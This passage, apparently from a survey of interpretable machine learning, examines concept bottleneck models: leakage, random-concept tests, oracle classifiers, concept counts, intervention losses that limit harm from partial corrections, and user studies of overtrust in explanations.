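Here ‖*w*‖ is the length of the imitated classifier's weight vector, and λ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. The error falls to zero once there are as many random units as activations.

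Far fewer units may be enough in practice. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's activations tend to vary in far fewer independent ways than there are neurons. If 512 activations were all weighted sums of the same 40 quantities, 40 random units would recover them exactly. The AlexNet layer that Dey and colleagues studied came fairly close to this case.

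A classifier doesn't need to recover the activations exactly, since it only has to give the right class the highest score. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built bottlenecks on a CLIP backbone with 512 activations, using random strings of dictionary words as concepts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 64 random phrases gave about 90% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a classifier that used the activations directly. With 60 concepts, phrases written for the task by a language model gave 90.9%, and random phrases gave 89.2%. The gap was larger on the bird photographs, where 400 meaningful phrases gave 65.1% and 400 random ones gave 52.2%.

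A high score with random concepts doesn't prove that the real concepts are wrong. A unit named "whiskers" may detect whiskers well even if the final layer also uses its exact value as part of a code. But we can't determine from the model's accuracy whether the unit detects whiskers well.

### Random words that work one at a time

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that a bottleneck model can stay accurate with random words as its concepts, even when each prediction uses only one or two. They built a version of VLG-CBM for 200 bird species with concepts such as "bird pizza", adding "bird" so that the detector would find at least some matches. The model nearly matched the original network's accuracy of 76.7%. This was unexpected because limiting each decision to a few concepts should prevent the final layer from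 rebuilding the activations, since one or two random numbers can't replace hundreds.

Random words worked because VLG-CBM checks each photograph only for the concepts listed for its class. Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for crows, and the training set has 30 photographs of each species. The detector checks the 30 crow photographs for bird pizza and mistakenly finds it in 20. The 5,970 photographs of other species are labeled as having no bird pizza, although the detector never checked them for it. The easiest way to predict these labels is to recognize crows, so the unit named "bird pizza" learns to do that.

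Sensible names have the same problem. If "black wings" is only on the list for crows, its unit can learn to recognize crows by any feature. "The model predicted 'crow' because the wings are black" would then mean little more than that the model predicted "crow" because it had recognized a crow. This is harder to notice than "bird pizza" because the explanation is plausible and most crows do have black wings.

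De Santis and colleagues also tested a version where the detector looked for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words, and real concepts did slightly better when each prediction used only a few concepts. This version removes the shortcut, but labeling ImageNet this way would take one graphics processor about 300 days.

### The oracle-classifier test

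A test with random concepts can show that accuracy is poor evidence that units match their names, but not which real units do. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for this match by replacing the learned final layer with an *oracle classifier*, which applies the true rule from concepts to classes. This oracle receives the model's own scores, whereas the concept oracle in the previous section received the true concept values. If the scores for "red", "striped" and "square" match their names, the oracle will correctly identify a red striped square. If the learned layer gets the class right and the oracle gets it wrong, the learned layer must be using the scores in a way that doesn't match their names.

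The test requires a task with a known rule, so Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects. Each of the 36 classes was a combination of a shape, a color and a texture, so guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. They trained several kinds of bottleneck and compared the two classifiers:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier |
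|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (Label-Free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (Label-Free CBM) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal that some concept scores were wrong. The oracle did barely better than guessing with VLG-CBM's scores, but VLG-CBM's concept accuracy was still 85%, so that measure did little to reveal the problem either. Concept accuracy was probably high because each object has only one shape, one color and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image. A unit that never detects its concept would still be right most of the time.

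The 4% figure may not apply to photographs. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues think it performed poorly because the test images showed geometric shapes on a white background. The oracle test is also hard to apply to most real tasks, such as diagnosis, because nobody can write down an exact rule that turns concepts into the answer.

A perfect oracle score doesn't rule out leakage. The bottleneck trained with true labels on images from the task predicted every concept correctly, but its learned final layer still used information in the scores beyond the named concepts. An established leakage measure, which is zero by definition for the oracle, was 0.56 for that layer. The oracle test therefore checks whether the scores support the right decision when they are interpreted by their names, but not whether the deployed model uses them that way.

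### Concepts learned from the wrong images

In the second row of the table, the labels were correct, but the images used to teach the concepts looked very different from those in the task. The concept units were right 98% of the time on images like the ones they had learned from, but 77% of the time on the task's images. A unit that learned "striped" from patterns filling a whole picture may not recognize the stripes on a small square. This is a risk for any post-hoc CBM that takes its concepts from Broden or another collection.

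Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. A simple classifier tries to tell from the backbone's activations whether an image comes from the borrowed collection or from the task. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the two sets is

2(1 − 2ε).

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. On the artificial images, it correlated above 0.9 with the concept units' loss of accuracy when they were moved from one set of images to another. For bird photographs and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to distrust borrowed concepts, although it doesn't show which decisions they affected.

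### Systematic errors in concept labels

A quarter of the labels in the table's third row were wrong, but the oracle still reached 98%. The mistakes CLIP and Grounding DINO made did much more damage because they were systematic.

If a labeler checks photographs for boats and flips 25% of its answers at random, it gives the label "boat" to about 75% of photographs with a boat and 25% of those without one. A unit trained on many of these labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so at best it gives a score of about 0.75 when there is a boat and 0.25 when there isn't. A cutoff at 0.5 still separates the two correctly.

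Now suppose the labeling model outputs "boat" whenever it detects water, and 10% of photographs show water without a boat. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, but the unit will learn to reproduce these errors because it can predict them from the water. It will detect a boat in every empty lake, and more training data won't help. The final layer can still use the score to recognize lakes, so the model's accuracy may not drop.

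Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition on a simple concept layer. Training on the wrong labels gives the same result as training on the right ones when the average of *δ* × *a* is zero for every backbone activation *a*, where *δ* is the error in the concept's label. Random flips don't strictly meet this condition, because they lower the labels of photographs with boats and raise the others. This moves the scores toward the middle, as in the first example, but doesn't make the unit detect something else.

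Anyone with true labels for a sample of images can look for systematic errors by correlating the labeling mistakes with the activations. In the artificial images, the mistakes of all three labeling models correlated with particular activations, while random mistakes did not. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues preferred Grounding DINO by this criterion. But of the three, the oracle did worst with Grounding DINO's concepts and best with DINOv3's. The correlations can show that errors are systematic, but differences this small are a poor basis for choosing a labeling model.

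### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Random units become more useful as their number grows, so Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing bottlenecks only when they use the same number of concepts. Their *Number of Effective Concepts* (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. A designer can lower it by penalizing the final layer's weights more heavily during training, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

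NEC counts weights, so it also limits how many concepts the model can use in total. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts, even if each decision needs only a few. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which may appear peeled or growing in a field. Recognizing both may take many concepts, although each photograph requires only some of them.

They therefore count contributions instead of weights. The *Number of Contributing Concepts* (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions, ignoring signs, cover a chosen share of the total contribution to a class score. This number is averaged over all images and classes. Suppose five concepts contribute 6, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 10. At a threshold of 95%, the count is four, because the first three concepts cover 90% and the first four cover 96%. At a threshold of 100%, NCC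 equals NEC.

NCC is the inverse of completeness, since it fixes the share of the score to be explained and counts the concepts needed to explain it. NCC is an average, so a model with an NCC of 5 can still make individual decisions that depend on many more concepts. An explanation of a single decision should therefore report the count for that image.

People are unlikely to notice a high count. Oikarinen and colleagues showed raters the five most important concepts behind a decision for two versions of Label-Free CBM, but not how much each one contributed. The top five often accounted for 60% to 70% of the decision in the version with few nonzero weights, but they accounted for only a few percent in the version without that limit. Raters found the two sets of explanations about equally reasonable.

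A low count doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts either, as VLG-CBM's results with random words show.

### Taking the concepts from the network itself

A language model that lists features for each class may choose some that the backbone can't detect or that don't help to separate the classes. In Mechanistic CBM, De Santis and colleagues instead extract the features the backbone has learned and then name them. They train an SAE on the backbone's activations. For each feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it and ten that don't activate it, half of which closely resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 then names the feature, but may not use the name of a class.

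De Santis and colleagues treat each SAE feature's name as only a hypothesis, so they train a new bottleneck unit for the named concept rather than using the feature itself. GPT-4.1 labels whether the concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, and the unit is trained on those labels. The images come from many classes and include some where the feature is active and some where it is inactive, so the labels aren't tied to one class as they were in VLG-CBM.

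With an NCC of 5 at a threshold of 95%, Mechanistic CBM was more accurate than the other bottlenecks:

| Images | Original network | Mechanistic CBM | VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | Label-Free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | – | 62.2% |

Its explanations are also easier to follow in De Santis and colleagues' examples. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a gray bird with a dark stripe through the eye, "black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64 points, "gray body with white underparts" 1.75 and "white wingbars on gray wings" 1.60. Concepts outside the top five contributed nothing after rounding. VLG-CBM chose the same species, but its four largest contributions came from concepts it had not detected, including red shoulders and a "large black spider".

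The labels remain a weak point. GPT-4.1's labels for bird concepts matched human labels 69.5% of the time. Showing it one image at a time instead of 25 raised this to 74.0%, but would have cost about 25 times as much. Some of the disagreements are probably human mistakes, since a single nonexpert had labeled each concept in each photograph. Nobody has shown that the remaining errors are random, and systematic errors would train the units to detect the wrong concepts.

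Another result suggests that accuracy on birds depends only loosely on the labels. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model that produced poorer names and labels, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. They suggest that the bird and skin datasets may be more prone to leakage because separating their classes requires less information.

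De Santis and colleagues also state that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage. On birds, Mechanistic CBM clearly outperformed its random-word version when predictions used three to five concepts, but the two had similar accuracy at ten or more. Even with few concepts, models trained on random words did much better than chance. De Santis and colleagues add that there is no systematic way to check whether any CBM has learned its concepts as intended, because the part that predicts the concepts remains a black box.

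### Spreading the concepts over a decision tree

In an ordinary bottleneck, any concept can affect any class. Wang and Paschke found a model that used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a photograph of a cat. Their *Concept Flow Model* prevents much of this by dividing the decision into steps, each with its own small set of concepts.

The method builds a tree by grouping classes whose images have similar CLIP activations. For the cat, the first step separates animals from vehicles using concepts such as "fur texture". Later steps separate domesticated animals from others, and then cats from dogs and horses. Each step produces a probability for every branch, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a small learned correction. If the model gives "animal" 0.9, "domesticated" 0.8 and "cat" 0.7, the probability of "cat" is about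 0.50. Concepts that belong only to the vehicle branch can't help distinguish a cat from a dog.

With the same total number of concepts, the tree was about as accurate as LaBo, an ordinary bottleneck with concepts from a language model, but it gained less from random phrases:

| Images and model | Effective concepts per class | Accuracy, real concepts | Accuracy, random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
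| CIFAR-10, ordinary bottleneck | 58 | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, tree | 7 | 91.6% | 76.5% |
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 358 | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| Birds, tree | 109 | 65.7% | 47.1% |

Wang and Paschke summarize such comparisons as the relative gain from using real concepts instead of random ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for the ordinary bottleneck, so the tree's accuracy depends more on what its concepts mean. But its accuracy with random phrases was 76.5%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so considerable leakage remains.

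The improvement seems to come mainly from giving each step fewer concepts. Random phrases have to separate the branches at every step, and dividing 60 phrases among four steps gives each only about 15. When Wang and Paschke gave every step as many random phrases as the ordinary bottleneck had in total, the tree became almost as accurate as that bottleneck. More steps can reduce leakage further, but they also reduce accuracy if the number of concepts is fixed. Harder tasks also need more concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts, and each bird species has 109 effective concepts.

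The tree doesn't ensure that the concepts in an explanation are present in the image. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, one of the active concepts was "orange streaks", which the bird didn't have. Wang and Paschke think the likely cause is that CLIP matches texts with whole images. A user who follows the path from "songbirds" to "belted kingfisher" would see a clear series of steps, but one of them relies on the missing streaks.

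## Correcting concepts to test whether the model relies on them

In the kingfisher example, the model predicted orange streaks that the bird didn't have. Someone who notices this kind of mistake in a bottleneck model can set the concept's score to its true value and have the model recompute its decision. This is called a *concept intervention*, and it can also test the explanation. Correcting the mistaken scores should improve the model's decisions if it relies on its concepts, but will change nothing if it predicts the concepts without using them to decide.

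### The original test

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections in 2020. In the knee X-ray model, they replaced the concept scores with the radiologists' values one at a time, in a fixed order, and recomputed the arthritis grade after each replacement. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale of 0 to 3. Correcting all ten turns the independent model into the concept oracle described earlier, which had an error of 0.16.

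Correcting the bird concepts was harder because the sequential and joint models score concepts on an unbounded scale, where complete certainty would require an infinite score. Koh and colleagues so set a true concept to the 95th percentile of its scores on the training photographs, and a false one to the 5th. They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who says that a wing is black also implies that it isn't red. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. They describe these results as optimistic because the simulated experts never made mistakes and all birds of a species had the same concept values.

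Corrections don't always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with very little weight on the concept loss, giving it the true concept values made its grades slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was linear than when it was a small neural network, even though the concept scores were equally accurate, and they couldn't explain why. A weak response to corrections is hard to interpret because the model may use the concept but handle the new value badly.

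### What a pass shows

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily as its simulated users corrected more concepts, and concludes that the models "truly leverage accurate concept information". That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that the models use only these concepts.

Suppose a model computes its score for "crow" as 2 × black wings + 3 × forest background, and predicts "crow" when the score is above 4. Shown a crow in a forest, it fails to detect the black wings, so the score is 3 and the prediction is wrong. Correcting the wings raises the score to 5 and fixes the prediction. The model passes the test, even though the forest contributes more to the score than the wings do. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) makes the same point about models with unnamed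 channels. These models can respond strongly to corrections while drawing much of their information from elsewhere.

Leakage can also make a model fail the test. In the earlier example of two species with black wings, the wing score was 0.91 for species A and 0.99 for species B. If a user confirms that the wings are black, and the program sets the score to its 95th percentile, every bird gets a 0.99. The model then identifies every bird as species B, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the user's information was correct.

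Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary bottleneck models, which they attribute to leaked information. They argue that leakage makes interventions invalid, because changing the score for a concept such as wings also changes whatever else that score encodes. Their minimal models, which use a penalty to pull each score toward a fixed value, responded best to corrections when the penalty was low or medium. On animal photographs, where all the models leaked little, the type of model made almost no difference.

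### Why some leakage may be necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. If a concept set for animals leaves out scales, a model that uses only those concepts will struggle to recognize reptiles. Few people would accept a large loss of accuracy for a cleaner explanation, so a useful model needs some way to get the missing information from the image. He thinks researchers should control this leakage so that the model still responds properly to corrections.

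A *hybrid bottleneck* supplies this information through a side channel of unnamed activations. Koh and colleagues had warned about such channels in 2020, because the unnamed activations might also encode the named concepts. If they encode wing color, correcting the wing color score leaves the old color in the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Let *X* be the image, *Y* the answer, *C* the true concepts, *Ĉ* their scores and *R* the unnamed activations. For a hybrid bottleneck, the conditions are:

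- **Sufficiency:** the unnamed activations contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but missing from the true concepts, or *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).
- **Localization:** each concept score adds as much information about the answer to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts, or *I*(*Y*; *Ĉᵢ* | *R*, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *Cᵢ* | *C*₋ᵢ).

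The subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*. If the true concepts narrow a photograph down to two equally likely species, sufficiency requires the unnamed activations to supply the one bit of information that distinguishes the two species. If those activations also encode wing color, the wing-color score adds no information beyond them, so localization fails whenever wing color matters to the answer.

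To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It measures how badly the model does after someone has corrected every concept:

*L*(int) = average of −log *P*(*y* | *c*, *R*),

where *P* is the probability that the label predictor gives to the right answer *y* when it receives the true concepts *c* and the unnamed activations. The lowest value this loss can reach is *H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*), which equals *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*). Training can't change the first term, because it depends only on the true concepts. Lowering the loss therefore means raising *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*), as sufficiency requires. This argument assumes that corrections leave the unnamed activations alone and that the label predictor is flexible enough to learn the right probabilities.

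The loss doesn't enforce localization directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the score that users correct is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else. To support this, he trained an ordinary network with no concept loss but treated 22 of its neurons as concept scores and "corrected" them during training. The neurons came to track their assigned concepts. On average, a neuron scored a photograph with its concept higher than one without it 81% of the time, where chance is 50%.

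Removing the unnamed part can similarly reduce a language model's performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that computes its output from concept contributions plus a residual that the concepts don't explain. Removing the residual raised the concepts' share of the output to 100% by construction, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, leveled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36.

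### A hybrid model with 500 unnamed activations

Espinosa Zarlenga tested his argument on the 200 bird species, using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. He compared his hybrid model, which had 500 unnamed activations, with an independent bottleneck model, which has little leakage. The hybrid identified 73.3% of birds correctly and the independent model 47.6%. Their concept scores were about equally good. The hybrid scored a photograph with the concept above one without it 93.7% of the time, and the independent model did so 93.9% of the time.

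Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's accuracy, but only when the hybrid was trained with the additional loss. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiment with all 112 concepts, even hybrids trained without the loss improved, though less than the independent model did.

He then checked whether the two models used concepts in the same way. Both have linear label predictors, so he listed the five largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared on both lists:

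| Models compared | Shared weights among the top five |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with the additional loss, and independent model | 4.31 |
| Two independent models with different random starting points | 4.45 |
| Hybrid without the additional loss, and independent model | 2.01 |

The first result is striking because the hybrid could have given its largest weights to any of 522 units, yet the overlap was almost as large as between two independent models. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the independent model interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid.

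### What the weights leave out

The largest weights don't show how much the unnamed activations contributed to a decision. Suppose the five largest weights for "crow" all belong to named concepts, and each of those concepts adds 2 points on one photograph. If each of the 500 unnamed activations adds 0.05 points, together they add 25. The named concepts then contribute 10 of the 35 points, or 29%, even though they have the five largest weights.

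The hybrid's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so the hybrid must have been right and the independent model wrong on at least 25.7% of photographs. The two models scored concepts about equally well and gave them similar weights, so the unnamed activations probably decided many of those cases. An explanation that listed only the concepts would omit those activations.

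It is also unclear how much of this leakage was needed to make up for missing concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) built a bird task with 22 concepts in the same way, and a linear classifier given the true concept values was right 84.9% of the time. If that holds for Espinosa Zarlenga's task, the independent model's low accuracy comes mostly from mistakes in its concept scores, and the unnamed activations may largely be making up for those mistakes. His argument is stronger for a set of animal photographs with only nine concepts, where the true concepts gave 76.2% accuracy and a model with unnamed units reached 91.8%.

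Debot and Marra propose a more direct measure of how much a model depends on its unnamed part, the *Sidechannel Independence Score*. They give that part values that don't depend on the image, for example by averaging over its values on the training data. The score is the share of decisions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything needed for the task.

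Debot and Marra also trained models with a penalty for changing their decisions when the unnamed part is disabled. In a linear model that judged whether a face looked young, the penalty shifted much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair, while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead estimates the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. When that share is close to zero, correcting concepts has no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment includes neither measure, so his results don't show how often the hybrid's decisions depended on its unnamed activations. To check the explanation for a single photograph, one could replace those activations with their average values and report how much the predicted species' lead changes.

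Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the hybrid's concepts may explain only part of a decision, but argues that partial explanations are useful because experts often explain decisions only partially and users can still correct the concepts. He adds that when some concepts are missing, the available ones can't fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either.

That last claim seems to confuse the model's decision with the correct answer. If a bottleneck passes on only yes or no for each concept, those values determine its decision, even when the decision is wrong because a concept is missing. These values can't fully explain which species the bird belongs to. The hybrid is better at identifying the species, but its decisions are harder to explain. A partial explanation can still be honest if it includes how much the unnamed activations contributed, like the "all other units" row in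 the bedroom example.

### How a correct concept can make the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, show that his two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Suppose a model adds one concept's score to one unnamed remainder. The right answer and the concept's true value are both 1, but the model scores the concept as 0. If the remainder is 1, the output is 0 + 1 = 1, which is right. Correcting the concept's score changes the output to 1 + 1 = 2, which is wrong, because the remainder had been making up for the mistake and didn't change.

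Their proof uses a case that comes as close as you like to meeting both conditions. The right answer is

*Y* = *C* + *bU*,

where *C* is a named concept, *U* is an unnamed one, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model gets *C* wrong with a small probability *p*. Its unnamed unit doesn't store *U* itself, but records whether *U* differs from the predicted value of *C*: 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can always work out *U* from the unit and the predicted concept, even when that prediction is wrong.

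Suppose *b* is 10, *C* is 1 and *U* is 0, so the right answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts that *C* is 0. This prediction matches *U*, so the unnamed unit is 0, and the output is 0 + 10 × 0 = 0, which is off by 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1. The unnamed unit is still 0, which means that *U* matches the concept, so the label predictor computes the output as if *U* were also 1. The output becomes 1 + 10 × 1 = 11, which is off by 10.

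Averaged over all inputs, the correction raises the squared error from *p* to *b*²*p*. If *p* is 1%, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localization holds exactly in this example, and the unnamed unit supplies all but about 0.08 of the one bit that sufficiency requires. Making *p* smaller brings the model even closer to sufficiency, but even then a large enough *b* can make the increase in error arbitrarily large.

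This doesn't refute everything Espinosa Zarlenga said. He already noted that benign leakage can't guarantee a good response to corrections, because that also depends on the label predictor. His additional loss would penalize this model heavily, since the model does badly once its only concept is corrected. But the loss measures performance only with every concept corrected, and users will usually correct just a few.

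A model can do well with none or all of its concepts corrected, but badly with only some corrected. Suppose a model subtracts one concept from another, and both have a true value of 1. If it scores both as 0, the errors cancel and its output of 0 is right. Correcting both also gives 0, but correcting only one gives 1 or −1, even though the model uses no unnamed activations.

### Measuring harm from partial corrections

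Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = *loss after correcting S* − *loss before any correction*,

averaged over the test examples, with the unnamed activations held fixed. A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse.

They first trained hybrid models on artificial data with five named concepts, so they could test all 120 orders of correcting them. Without either additional loss, 84% of the orders produced a harmful state at some point. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss eliminated the average harm after all five corrections, but correcting only some of the concepts was still harmful in some cases.

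To reduce this harm, Verghese and colleagues added a *monotonic intervention loss*, which penalizes the model whenever correcting one more concept makes its prediction worse:

*L*(mono) = average of max(0, ℓ(*S* plus concept *i*) − ℓ(*S*)).

Here ℓ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in parentheses. Training picks random sets of concepts that someone has already corrected, then adds one more. The penalty can't alter the concept scores directly, so the model has to adjust its unnamed activations and label predictor.

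They then tested the losses on bird photographs. They chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts, trained three hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019. Partial corrections gave a different picture:

| Training | Largest partial harm, averaged over concept sets | Orders with a harmful partial correction | Accuracy before corrections |
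|---|---|---|---|
| *L*(int) only | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| *L*(int) and *L*(mono) | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by about 93% and barely affected accuracy, which was 77.94% with neither loss. The concept scores were slightly less accurate than with neither loss, but more accurate than with *L*(int) alone. Harm tended to be greater when the concept set left out more information about the species.

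The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. Even a rise of 0.0054 lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the right species by only about 0.5%. But an average over photographs can hide much larger effects on individual ones, where some corrections may help and others do serious damage. These results don't show how much harm corrections can do on a single photograph, which someone correcting a single explanation needs to know.

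Correcting concepts in random order is another limitation, because a radiologist would probably start with the concepts that looked wrong or seemed most important. Verghese and colleagues leave such choices to future work. Random orders may also produce some implausible combinations, such as a bird's corrected wing color conflicting with a related concept that hasn't been corrected yet.

### Updating the unnamed part as well

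These experiments hold the unnamed activations fixed, even though a correction may reveal that they are wrong too. Marcou and colleagues built a model that updates them. For each input, it estimates how errors in the concepts and the unnamed units tend to vary together. With one concept and one unnamed unit, the update is

*new r* = *r* + (*covariance of r and z* / *variance of z*) × (*corrected z* − *z*),

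where *r* is the unnamed unit's expected value and *z* is the concept's score. In the simple addition example, if the ratio were −1, correcting the concept from 0 to 1 would lower the remainder from 1 to 0. The output would then stay at 1, the right answer.

On the bird task with 22 concepts, this model had 20 unnamed units and an accuracy of 68.2% before corrections. Two models that passed on only a yes or no for each concept reached 47.9% and 49.0%. Correcting all 22 concepts raised this model's accuracy above 90%, which is higher than a linear classifier could reach using the true concepts alone.

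Updating the unnamed units wasn't enough on its own. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unnamed units to 500 and left out Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about as well as it had with 20 units. The researchers warn that the estimated covariance may be too small for a correction to change the unnamed units much. They didn't measure how often partial corrections do harm.

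The update makes corrections harder to interpret as a test of the explanation, even when it makes them more useful. If correcting "black wings" changes the decision, part of the effect may have come through unnamed units that changed at the same time. A checker can separate out that part by making the correction twice, once with those units held fixed and once with the update.

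## Testing what people conclude from the explanations

In the experiments described so far, programs that always had access to the true value of each concept made the corrections. A person has to notice a mistake before correcting it, and may instead accept a wrong answer because the explanation sounds reasonable. Only experiments with people can measure how often that happens.

### Liking, predicting, trusting and deciding

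Suppose someone reads that a model chose "bedroom" because it saw a bed, a lamp and a painting. A researcher could measure four different outcomes:

- **Liking:** whether the reader finds the explanation clear, satisfying or useful.
- **Predicting:** whether the reader can work out what the model will answer for a photograph.
- **Trusting:** whether the reader believes in the model and accepts its answers.
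- **Deciding:** whether the reader classifies photographs more accurately with the explanation than without it.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies. Explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on measured understanding.

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solving a puzzle were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, but only the useful ones raised their scores. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people rated two conflicting explanations shown together as more useful than one alone, but the conflicting pair did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification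 app liked concept explanations because they resemble human reasoning, but found the numbers overwhelming. The ratings of Label-Free CBM's concept names, and of units in the AlexNet and FaCT studies, also do not show what people would do with a model's decision.

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the correlation between people's stated trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, and people relied on wrong answers most when their stated trust was highest. These correlations are calculated from averages for each level of trust, so they probably overstate how well one person's rating predicts that person's behavior.

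### How to measure overtrust

Overtrust is visible only when the model or the explanation is wrong. If a model never makes a mistake, someone who accepts every answer gets the same results as someone who checks every answer. Researchers therefore need to include errors and report separately how often people accept right and wrong answers. They also need a group that works without the model, since people may make some of the same mistakes on their own.

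Many studies report only how often people agreed with the model. If *a* is the rate of agreement and *m* is the model's accuracy, people followed at least this share of its errors:

(*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), when *a* is greater than *m*.

For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and people accept 90 of the 100. Even if they accepted all 80 right answers, they also accepted 10 of the 20 wrong ones, or 50%. They might instead have accepted all 20 wrong answers and 70 of the right ones.

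Another measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call false trust. Their design is useful for comparison because half the answers were wrong, and the questions were hard enough that most participants couldn't check them. Three of their five conditions show why the choice of measure matters:

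| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

When an argument for the answer was added, people accepted more wrong answers, but their acceptance of right answers rose even more. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, therefore fell. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If people accepted 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones from a model that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be 8%. The two acceptance rates are easier to compare across studies.

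### Predicting a model's output from its concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people could use concepts to predict a scene classifier's output. They recruited 125 people online and showed each person ten photographs. Three groups marked the concepts they saw in each photograph, choosing from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The interface used their marks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

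| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognized | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all four explanations carried some information. But the concepts took longer to use than the example images and gave little or no advantage, especially since results varied widely between participants.

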